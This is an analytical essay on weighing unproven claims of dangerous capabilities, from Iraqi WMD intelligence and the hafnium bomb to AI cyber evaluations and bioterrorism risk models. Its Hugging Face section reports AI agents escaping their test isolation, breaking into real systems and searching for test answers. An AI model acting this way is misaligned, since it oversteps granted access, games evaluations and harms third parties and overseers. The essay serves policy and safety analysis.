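Historians who have read the regime's records dispute this account. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages, and that the Iraqi general who called it "deterrence by doubt" later took the phrase back. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his leadership that nothing was left, "not even one screw". Helfont thinks Saddam resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed the security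 service that protected him from coups, while the Americans were trying to overthrow him.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that new admissions made sanctions relief unlikely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates, and Helfont explains that this led officials to contradict one another.

The historians probably have the better evidence, since the officials in the records were talking among themselves before the war, while the prisoners were talking to their captors. But Saddam seldom wrote his instructions down, so the lack of a document doesn't prove that he had no such strategy. On either account, he had reasons to obstruct inspectors even if he had no weapons, so in 2002 his obstruction was only weak evidence that he had them.

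Analysts had good reason to suspect Saddam Hussein. Before the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence agencies had not detected a coordinated nuclear programme and judged that an Iraqi bomb was probably most of a decade away. They learned after the war that Iraq had been much closer. Because a lack of evidence had wrongly reassured them before, analysts began to treat it as a sign of concealment. Over the next twelve years, they did not write a single paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons.

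The commission doubted that the agencies would have reached the right answer even with better analysis. But it said they should have been much less certain and should have told policymakers how little evidence they had.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, died of anthrax. The official death toll was 66, according to HISTORY.com's *Deadly anthrax poison released from Soviet bio-weapons plant* (2009). American agencies believed the victims had inhaled spores that escaped by accident from a military microbiology facility in the city. If so, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because people can catch anthrax by eating infected livestock.

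Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, were inclined to believe the Soviet account, partly because of the accusers' record. In 1981, the United States had alleged that Communist forces in Asia were attacking people with toxins known as "yellow rain". Meselson helped show that the samples were bee droppings full of pollen. The National Security Archive suggests that this made him more doubtful when the same agencies blamed a military laboratory for the anthrax. The agencies also could not say how much anthrax had escaped or how, and estimates of the deaths ranged from about 60 to nearly 1,000.

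A false accusation is a good reason to trust the accuser less, but the Soviet government also had a strong motive to lie about Sverdlovsk and would not let foreign investigators visit. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* recounts how a Soviet scientist, Pyotr Burgasov, brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States in 1988. Such evidence is hard to weigh because an official who chooses what to show can leave out whatever doesn't fit.

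Then people from the Soviet biological weapons programme began to leave the country. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, Ken Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, and both described a very large secret effort. It included the plant in Kazakhstan that needed five years to produce another institute's weapon. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, more or less supported Alibek's account when he admitted the accident, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World Discovering*.

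Curveball was a defector too, so we can't assume that defectors in general are reliable or unreliable. Pasechnik and Alibek defected separately, and Western officials could question them in person and compare what they said. Yeltsin had nothing obvious to gain by confirming a story that embarrassed his country.

Yeltsin also let in foreign investigators, including Meselson and his colleague Jeanne Guillemin, in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line. The zone ran parallel to the wind that had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak. The team concluded that the facility had released anthrax into the air.

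This evidence could easily have contradicted the American claim. If infected meat had caused the outbreak, the cases should have followed the places where people bought and ate it. The dead livestock alone would fit either explanation, since sick animals could have been the source of the meat. But infected meat would not explain why the cases fell in a narrow line downwind of a laboratory. Meselson had doubted the American claim, so he had no reputation to protect by confirming it. He called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*.

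The map of victims is almost definitive evidence of where the anthrax came from, though some Russian officials still blame contaminated meat. It can't show how large the weapons programme was, or even that the facility was making weapons, because a vaccine laboratory could also have an accident. For evidence of the weapons programme, we depend on the defectors and the Russian admissions.

For over a decade, the American agencies had the right explanation but could not prove it. Their critics were right to ask for better evidence, but they wrongly expected it to support a different explanation. Much of the decisive information, such as where people had lived and worked and which way the wind was blowing, had existed since 1979, but outsiders could not collect it until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

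### The hafnium bomb

One isomer of the metal hafnium stores extra energy in its nucleus and releases it as gamma rays so slowly that half of any sample remains after 31 years. In January 1999, the physicist Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas reported that he had sped up the release by aiming X-rays at a sample. If people could release all the energy at will, they might be able to build a small and extremely powerful bomb.

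The evidence was a single experiment with a second-hand dental X-ray machine. Physics Today's *Conflicting results on a long-lived nuclear isomer of hafnium have wider implications* explains that the effect Collins reported was about a million times larger than nuclear theory predicts. Critics saw a slim chance that the electrons around the nucleus could account for it. But a small experiment that contradicts well-tested theory by a factor of a million is more likely to be wrong than the theory is.

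In APS's *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Peter Zimmerman recalls that while he was at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, he and a colleague saw obvious failings in the paper's theory and data analysis. Later that year, as chief scientist of the government's arms control agency, he asked for a review by JASON, an independent group of scientists. JASON called the result "a priori implausible" and "inconclusive, at best", according to Fourmilab (2006), which also mentions a separate critical evaluation by Zimmerman's former institute. Zimmerman had a connection to both reviews, so they were somewhat less independent than they look. A review could also show only that nobody had good reason to believe in the effect, not that the effect was absent.

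The experiments were more decisive. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001) reported that scientists from three national laboratories had used X-rays more than 100,000 times as intense as those from the dental machine and seen no triggering. Collins replied that the X-rays had the wrong energy. According to Damn Interesting's *Half science and hafnium bombs*, the scientists repeated the test within the energy range he had specified and again saw none, and he then blamed other details of the experiment.

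This null result is much stronger than the one in the 2025 trial of novices with LLMs, which excluded only increases of more than about 2.6 times. According to figures from Argonne National Laboratory, where the tests took place, the physicists excluded any triggering stronger than about one ten-thousandth of what Collins had reported. The tests weren't sensitive enough to detect the millionth that theory predicts, so they can't show that X-rays have no effect, but an effect that small would be useless for building a bomb.

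Military interest continued anyway. Weinberger (2006) writes in *Superbomb* that the State Department demanded briefings, the CIA looked into hafnium, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, planned to spend tens of millions of dollars. A Pentagon list of military technologies said the isomer had the potential to "revolutionize all aspects of warfare". According to Damn Interesting, there were also rumours that other countries had programmes. Such rumours can keep people taking a claim seriously without adding any evidence for it, because each government may be reacting to the others' interest.

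DARPA exists to fund long shots, and an idea with a tiny chance of changing warfare may be worth a cheap test. But other physicists had already tested this idea. After 2001, anyone funding more work needed a reason to think that those physicists had missed an effect at least 10,000 times stronger than the weakest one they could have detected, or that their test conditions really had suppressed it.

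Collins's supporters say they have that reason. Wikipedia's *Hafnium controversy* lists further papers by his team that reported the effect, using other X-ray sources. It also mentions an independent test for DARPA that supposedly succeeded but that the team "could not" publish. It is useful for a team to repeat its own experiment, but it may also repeat its mistakes. An unpublished confirmation does little to outweigh published failures, because outsiders can't check it for errors. DARPA was right to ask for an independent test, but publishing the data, whatever they showed, would have settled more.

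### AI cyber attack in a simulated network

Researchers need two groups of novices and several weeks to find out whether an LLM helps a novice in a laboratory. But an AI system can carry out a whole cyberattack itself, so evaluators can tell it to attack a test network and see how far it gets. If it succeeds, even someone with no hacking skill could do the same, as long as he can get the model, run it and avoid its safeguards. Since he could have done almost nothing unaided, the model's success rate is a fair first estimate of his uplift. A professional could already do the work, so he mainly saves time and can attack more targets at once.

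When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model too dangerous to release to everyone. Such a warning can also serve as advertising, so an outside check was valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published one in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

AISI's main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AppSec Adventures blog's summary of the results (2026). Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag"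 challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any challenges at that level.

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But one success would have been enough to show that a model can complete such an attack at all.

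AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That increase isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, so this result is stronger evidence.

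AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was unclear whether their results reflected a new trend or a single jump.

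### What the simulation left out

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. AISI was open about the other limits. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability* quotes AISI as saying that it had "explicitly directed" the model to attack and given it access to the network, and that the networks were vulnerable.

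Leaving out defenders could make a large difference. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that completes the whole attack 30% of the time must then succeed at each step about 96% of the time. If defenders reduced that to 90%, the model would complete the attack only about 3% of the time. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but small obstacles still add up over a long attack.

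An attacker can also try again, and software makes this easy. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But on a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's test can't show which of these effects would matter more.

Sceptics had further objections. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that on simpler, isolated tasks Mythos Preview scored about the same as other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* took the April results to mean that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. In *Mythos or mirage*, published on the website of Airbus's security business, Jowers (2026) urged companies to look past the marketing and consider the practical burdens of using such a model for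 defence.

The first objection is correct but doesn't address the new capability, which was stringing many steps together without a person. A model may be no better than others at each step and still be the only one that can complete a whole attack. Help Net Security went somewhat further than the evidence. AISI had not tested the model on a hardened network, so whether it would fail against one was still unknown. Jowers's warning was mostly about whether the model is useful to defenders, and it may be right even if attacks are just as likely to succeed.

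### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations, on systems that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got around the isolation and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure before breaking into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity.

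OpenAI said that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The intrusion resolved some of the sceptics' objections. AISI had directed its model to attack and had given it access to a simulated network, whereas nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. So AI agents can carry out a serious intrusion against a real business without a human choosing the target.

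The Hugging Face breach did not show how well the agents would do against a bank or an electricity company, which may have stronger defences. One successful intrusion also isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) notes that OpenAI never intended to release the main model. A criminal using a public product might therefore achieve less. But an attacker who wanted to do damage would have less reason to be cautious than agents trying to pass a test.

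The case also provides little evidence about catastrophe, because breaking into a company is very different from causing mass casualties. The harm from an intrusion depends on which systems the attacker can reach and how well people can keep essential services running without them.

The evidence that the intrusion happened is strong, because both OpenAI, whose models did it, and Hugging Face, which they attacked, have described it. The two companies have different interests, and neither gains from inventing such a story. The evidence about its causes is weaker. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report traces the behaviour back to May, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that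 led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* explains. Outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of the weeks in which the problem developed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The testing was also flawed, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into systems while assuming that they couldn't break out of the one containing them. An evaluator who doesn't yet know how capable a model is has to design its isolation for the most capable it might be.

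### What separated the true claims from the false

The table lists, for each claim, a result that should have counted against it and what people saw when they looked.

| Claim | Result that would count against it | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had mobile biological laboratories | The site does not match Curveball's description | A wall blocked the route, and analysts explained it away |
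| Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility | The cases do not follow the wind | Most cases lay in a narrow zone downwind |
| X-rays can release the energy in hafnium | Far stronger X-rays have no effect | They had no effect, and Collins blamed the test conditions |
| AI can complete a network attack alone | The model fails every attempt | It completed three of ten, and a newer version six of ten |

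The claims that held up had passed tests they could have failed. The people who believed the false claims had also seen tests, but they found reasons to set aside the unwelcome results. Such reasons are sometimes good, since a replication can use the wrong settings and a government can build a wall to deceive a satellite. Evaluators can test such a reason by checking what it predicts. The physicists did this when they repeated their experiment at the energies Collins had asked for. The analysts who suspected a temporary wall do not seem to have done a similar check.

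The cases also differed in whether outsiders could confirm the claim. Outsiders could not reproduce the effect that Collins's team reported. Investigators who had doubted the American account of Sverdlovsk later confirmed it, and a government institute found that Mythos Preview had much of the ability its developer had described. In the Iraq case, no outsider could repeat the crucial observation because it was one man's memory.

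The number of sources behind a claim was a poor guide to its reliability until someone asked where each source had got its information. Several agencies and four informants supported the estimate on Iraq, but its biological claim would not have held up without Curveball. For Sverdlovsk, the defectors, Yeltsin and the map of victims each provided independent evidence.

Confidence and plausibility were less useful for judging the claims. The agencies were highly confident about Iraq, and Saddam's history made their claim more plausible than the claim that a dental X-ray machine could set off a bomb, but both were false. Scepticism was no safer as a general rule, since it led good scientists to the wrong conclusion about Sverdlovsk.

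By these standards, the research on LLMs and biological weapons is uneven. The large laboratory trial could have come out either way, but nobody has repeated it, and several of the planning trials come from companies testing their own models.

Two of these four claims were false, but four selected cases can't show how often such claims are false. All four attracted a great deal of attention, and somebody eventually checked each one, at least in part. The selection leaves out claims that people quietly dropped and claims that nobody has been able to test. To estimate how often such warnings are right, researchers would have to list every warning of a certain kind from a given period, regardless of how it turned out, and follow up on all of them.

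## From study results to an estimate of risk

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured how many novices completed a set of tasks. To judge how likely a catastrophe is, an official also needs estimates of how many people could carry out an attack, what share of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would succeed, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected number of deaths per year.

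An LLM could change any of these numbers. It could teach laboratory skills, improve planning, help an attacker choose something deadlier, or persuade more people that an attack is worth trying. A trial usually measures only one of these effects, so people have to estimate the others using judgement.

### A model of one kind of attack

Righetti (2025) does this calculation in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. He considers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Because this excludes states and groups like Aum Shinrikyo, his figures are better read as a minimum for total biological risk.

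The table gives his central estimates for three kinds of people, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who could afford the equipment | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
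| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

(Some of Righetti's summary tables use slightly different values. They also label the third row as the share who would be caught, although the numbers are the share who would succeed.)

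Multiplying 150,000 biologists by 20% and 65% leaves about 19,500 who could do it. At 0.3 per million, the chance that one of them tries in a given year is about 0.59%. The graduates add 0.16% and everyone else 0.03%, for a total of 0.77%. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20%, which brings the annual risk to about 0.15%, or one such epidemic about every 650 years. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4%. If an epidemic occurs, he expects about 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

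The biologists make up less than a tenth of a percent of the people in the model but contribute about three-quarters of the risk. This is because Righetti assumes they are 20 times as likely as other graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try.

Some of the inputs are much better supported than others. Education statistics give a fair idea of how many people hold the relevant degrees. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly about laboratory success. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside her own field, and others that most novices could manage with online resources. The figure of 20% for an epidemic comes largely from private conversations, so outsiders can't check it.

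Willingness to attack is the weakest input. Righetti found about two past cases in 30 years that seemed comparable, which implies a rate of about 0.01 per million graduates per year. The rate of attempts to assassinate American presidents would imply about 0.1, and survey answers for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100. He settled on 0.03. However, public records may miss many attempts. For one toxin, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told him the true number was above ten.

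Righetti reports about 2,000 expected deaths per year, but this is the median of his simulations, and a few of them have extremely high death tolls. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, which roughly fits his range of 146 to 35,000, the average is about four times the median. An official who wants the expected number of deaths needs the average.

### Where the increase comes from

Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus by ten percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic would then rise to about 1.0%, and expected deaths to 14,000 a year, before any new safeguards.

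Multiplying his central estimates one change at a time shows how much each assumption contributes.

| Assumption added | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success doubles to 40%, and other people's rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as willing to try | 1.13% |

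(Righetti's own total is 1.05%, because he simulated the whole range of each input.)

The trial would measure only the first of these changes, which roughly triples the risk. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the assumption that more people would try, and no laboratory trial can test that. An easier method would plausibly attract more attackers, but Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda, even though it showed how much harm an epidemic can do.

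He left the third row of the inputs unchanged even though the AI system is now good at planning. He reasons that the system helps people plan, but the extra people who now succeed in the laboratory are less able than those who could have succeeded unaided, and the two effects roughly cancel.

The length of a trial matters too. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month's work, about a third would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. So an AI system has to help quickly to add many new attackers, and an eight-week trial is well suited to detecting that. But when he combined these figures with a survey of experts and forecasters, 63% of the successes by unaided graduates came from people who kept going for at least a year, and a short trial can't show how much an LLM would help them.

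A simple formula connects a novice trial to the overall risk. If novices account for a share *s* of the baseline risk, and an LLM multiplies their success rate by *U* while changing nothing else, the overall risk is multiplied by

1 + *s*(*U* − 1)

In Righetti's baseline, *s* is about 0.24, so a fivefold uplift for novices would roughly double the total risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The similarity to Righetti's result is partly luck, since the forecasters' question also covered laboratory accidents, but both results suggest that the overall risk rises much less than novices' success rate.

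Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review his model and give their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with the AI system, a little below his. This agreement is modest support for his estimates, because the reviewers had seen them in a draft and may have been influenced by them.

### What experts thought a test score would mean

Researchers can also skip the multiplication and ask people for the final probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity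 and laboratory biology.

The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The participants then considered 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute memo on the same study, specifies that each capability was assumed to have appeared by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

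The experts expected safeguards to remove about 90% of the added risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. That fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if major economies required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. These figures are opinions about the measures' combined effect, and no single company can put all the measures in place, since it can't stop a competitor from publishing its weights.

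The median respondent expected LLMs to match the top virologists only after 2030. Williams and colleagues, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

It doesn't follow that the risk had already risen to 1.5%. People who expected this result after 2030 had to imagine it arriving by early 2026, which would mean AI was advancing far faster than they had thought. Some of the added risk they saw probably came from other effects of such rapid progress. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, which began after o3 had matched the virologists, the median estimate was 0.3%, even though the question counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. Some participants may not have known about o3, but the lower median makes it hard to treat 1.5% as the experts' current view.

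Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants in that survey answered again after learning that the laboratory trial had found no significant uplift. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The middle half of the original forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread, so the trial changed the typical forecast far less than the forecasts differed from one another.

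Participants in the first survey underestimated how soon LLMs would do well on a written test, while participants in the second overestimated how much LLMs would help novices in a laboratory. We can't correct both errors by assuming that experts are generally too worried or too relaxed.

### Updating on the laboratory trial

The forecasters revised their estimates by judgement. Bayes' rule, which adjusts the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence, shows how far the trial's main result should change the estimate of someone who had no view beforehand.

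Mid-2025 LLMs might multiply a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by 1 (no effect), 1.4 or 3. In this example, each of these three hypotheses starts with a probability of one in three. The trial's risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because a halving and a doubling are then equally far from no effect. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is (ln 2.62 − ln 0.24) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.61. If the true uplift is *h*, the relative probability of a result like the trial's is

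exp[−(ln 0.79 − ln *h*)² ÷ (2 × 0.61²)]

| True uplift | Starting probability | Relative probability of the result | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.93 | 56% |
| 1.4-fold | 33% | 0.64 | 39% |
| Threefold | 33% | 0.09 | 5% |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, each updated probability is the figure in the third column divided by the column's total, 1.66. Calculating the standard error from the numbers who succeeded gives 0.65 instead of 0.61, and the updated probabilities become 54%, 39% and 7%. The method is approximate when so few people succeed, so the difference can be ignored.

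The trial is strong evidence against a threefold uplift but very weak evidence on whether LLMs help a little or not at all. The starting probabilities also matter. Someone who began 60% sure of a threefold uplift, and split the rest equally between the other two possibilities, would end at about 15%. That is a large drop, but it is still about three times the probability reached by the person who started with no view.

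We can put these results into the formula for overall risk. With equal starting probabilities, the average uplift is 1.8 before the trial and about 1.26 after it. If novices account for 24% of a baseline risk of 0.15%, the estimate of annual risk with LLMs falls from about 0.18% to 0.16%. The estimate changes very little because most of the risk in this model comes from people who weren't in the trial. An LLM that doubled the biologists' success rate would raise the risk to about 0.27%, which is higher than the risk from an LLM that tripled every novice's success rate.

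### Discounting a result for its age

These probabilities apply to the LLMs in the trial, which METR calls a "mid-2025 snapshot". Applying them to a newer model requires an assumption about how much the models have changed.

A simple way to make the assumption explicit is to choose a probability that uplift moves up one level each year, from none to 1.4-fold or from 1.4-fold to threefold. If that probability is 30%, then after a year the chance of no uplift is 56% × 0.7, or about 39%. The chance of threefold uplift is the original 5% plus 30% of the 39% originally assigned to 1.4-fold, or about 17%. After two years, the chance of threefold uplift is about 30%, close to the 33% estimated before the trial.

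The 30% chance of moving up is a guess, and the result depends on it. At 10%, the probability of a threefold uplift after a year is 9%, and at 50% it is 25%. An evaluator should therefore show the result for several values and say what evidence favours one over another. The analysis of the participants' transcripts supports a fairly high value, because it found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hurt LLM users most. The forecasters in the second survey expected LLM users to do only slightly better with 2026 models, which implies a low value. But the first survey's participants had misjudged the speed of progress on a related test by years, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such predictions.

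METR points out that the trial gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do, which experts had argued about for years. The LLM group's success rate may already be out of date, but the internet group's rate of 6.6% should stay useful for a while, since people without LLMs learn laboratory work about as fast as they did in 2025.

A null result also becomes outdated sooner than a positive one. If an LLM had tripled novices' success in 2025, a more capable successor without safeguards would probably help at least as much, and attackers might still be able to use the old one. But a finding that an old LLM didn't help is only weak evidence about whether its successors would.

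### Are such numbers worth having?

The main objection is that these calculations turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research of its time as "nascent, often speculative in nature", and an estimate calculated from speculative inputs is also speculative. Righetti reports that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached very different conclusions with similar models. For the same input, some reviewers of his own model gave 90% ranges that did not overlap.

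An earlier forecasting tournament shows how much the availability of data matters. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the risk of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, at 0.85% and 1% respectively. People have long experience of natural epidemics but none of engineered ones, and the two groups' estimates of the risk of human extinction from an engineered pathogen differed a hundredfold, with experts at 1% and superforecasters at 0.01%.

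People who refuse to give a number are usually relying on one anyway. An official who calls the risk negligible and leaves a model unrestricted has in effect judged that the probability is low enough to ignore, but nobody can examine that estimate or find the part that is wrong. Readers can challenge Righetti's inputs one at a time and substitute their own in the interactive version of his risk model that he published. We also would not know that experts misjudged when LLMs would succeed on the virology test if they had not written down a date.

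This reply is a good reason to state a guess, but not to trust it. "About 1% a year" is misleading without the range of 0.15% to 13% that Righetti gives with it. The relative increase is somewhat safer to quote than the absolute risk, because some of the most uncertain inputs cancel out. For example, if an LLM doesn't change the chance that a released virus spreads, that chance doesn't affect how many times greater the risk becomes. An official still needs the absolute risk to compare the harm with the cost of a safeguard.

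A rough estimate can be enough if every value in its range would lead to the same decision. If not, the model at least shows which input to investigate first. In Righetti's model, that is mainly the number of people who would attempt an attack, and he thinks government agencies may have unpublished records that could narrow the range for that number.

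## Deciding on safeguards before uplift is shown

An official who has to decide about a model this month can't wait for better estimates. Scientists lose help they could have used if she imposes safeguards because of a false claim, and those safeguards prevent nothing, but if she ignores a true claim, people may die in an attack that safeguards would have stopped. The Belfer Center counts both mistakes as risks to American security, because overreaching rules could slow biomedical research and weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse.

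The harm from acting on a false claim depends on the action. The claim about Iraq's weapons helped to justify an invasion that nobody could undo, whereas a company can remove a chatbot filter that turns out to be unnecessary.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability of a certain catastrophe in a given year, *L* the loss it would cause, *s* the share of that loss that a safeguard would prevent on average, and *C* the safeguard's yearly cost. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The safeguard removes a share *s* of this, so it is worth having if

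*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* × *s* gives the lowest probability at which the safeguard pays, *C* ÷ (*L* × *s*). Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the expected loss from a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. It breaks even at 50 million ÷ 500 billion, or 0.01% a year. (If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a trillion dollars corresponds to 100,000 deaths.)

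For an unproven claim, *p* is the probability that the claim is true multiplied by the annual probability of catastrophe that the capability would add. In Righetti's model, an AI system that greatly helped science graduates would raise the annual chance of a deadly epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.05%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. An official who sees one chance in ten that an AI system has this capability should therefore use 0.09% for *p*. That is nine times the break-even figure, so she can be right to act even if she thinks the claim is probably false.

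Her answer also depends on how much the safeguard costs and how well it works. The table keeps the loss at $1 trillion.

| Yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 50% | 0.01% |
| $50 million | 5% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 2% |

At a probability of 0.09%, only the safeguard in the first row is worth its cost. A filter might prevent as little as 5% of the loss if attackers can switch to another company's model, or to one whose weights anyone can download. The cost may also be much larger than what the developer spends. If filters waste 5% of a year's work for each of 200,000 biologists, and a year's work is worth $100,000, that alone comes to $1 billion. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the safeguard, because they may differ on how much of the loss it would prevent or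 how much it would cost.

A developer pays for the engineers and computing that safeguards require and may lose some customers, but strangers would suffer most of the harm from an attack, and researchers put up with refused requests. A company that counted only its own gains and losses could therefore adopt too few safeguards or too many.

### When the imagined loss is enormous

One objection to the rule is that a large enough imagined loss can justify any safeguard. If someone claims the catastrophe would cost a thousand trillion dollars, the break-even probability falls from one in 10,000 to one in ten million. Nobody can show a danger is less likely than that, so it seems we would have to act on any sufficiently frightening story.

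But anyone can tell a frightening story about the safeguard too. Perhaps the filter will stop a researcher from finding the vaccine that would have ended the next pandemic, and nobody can show that the chance of this is below one in ten million either. If both sides rely on imagination alone, we can't use the rule to decide whether to adopt the safeguard.

Evidence of a mechanism can decide whether to adopt safeguards when the other arguments are balanced. For an AI model, this means evidence that it helps with a step that would otherwise stop attackers. The hafnium bomb had no evidence of a mechanism after the 2001 experiments failed to find the effect. The evidence for LLMs is incomplete but much better, because models have beaten specialists at troubleshooting and people have written better plans with help from models.

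A safeguard that passes the break-even test can still be a poor use of money. At a *p* of 0.09%, the $50 million filter prevents $450 million of expected loss. If spending the same money on screening orders for synthetic DNA would prevent $900 million, the screening should come first. This comparison is most useful to governments, which can move money between programmes. A company that cancels its filter probably won't spend the savings on DNA screening.

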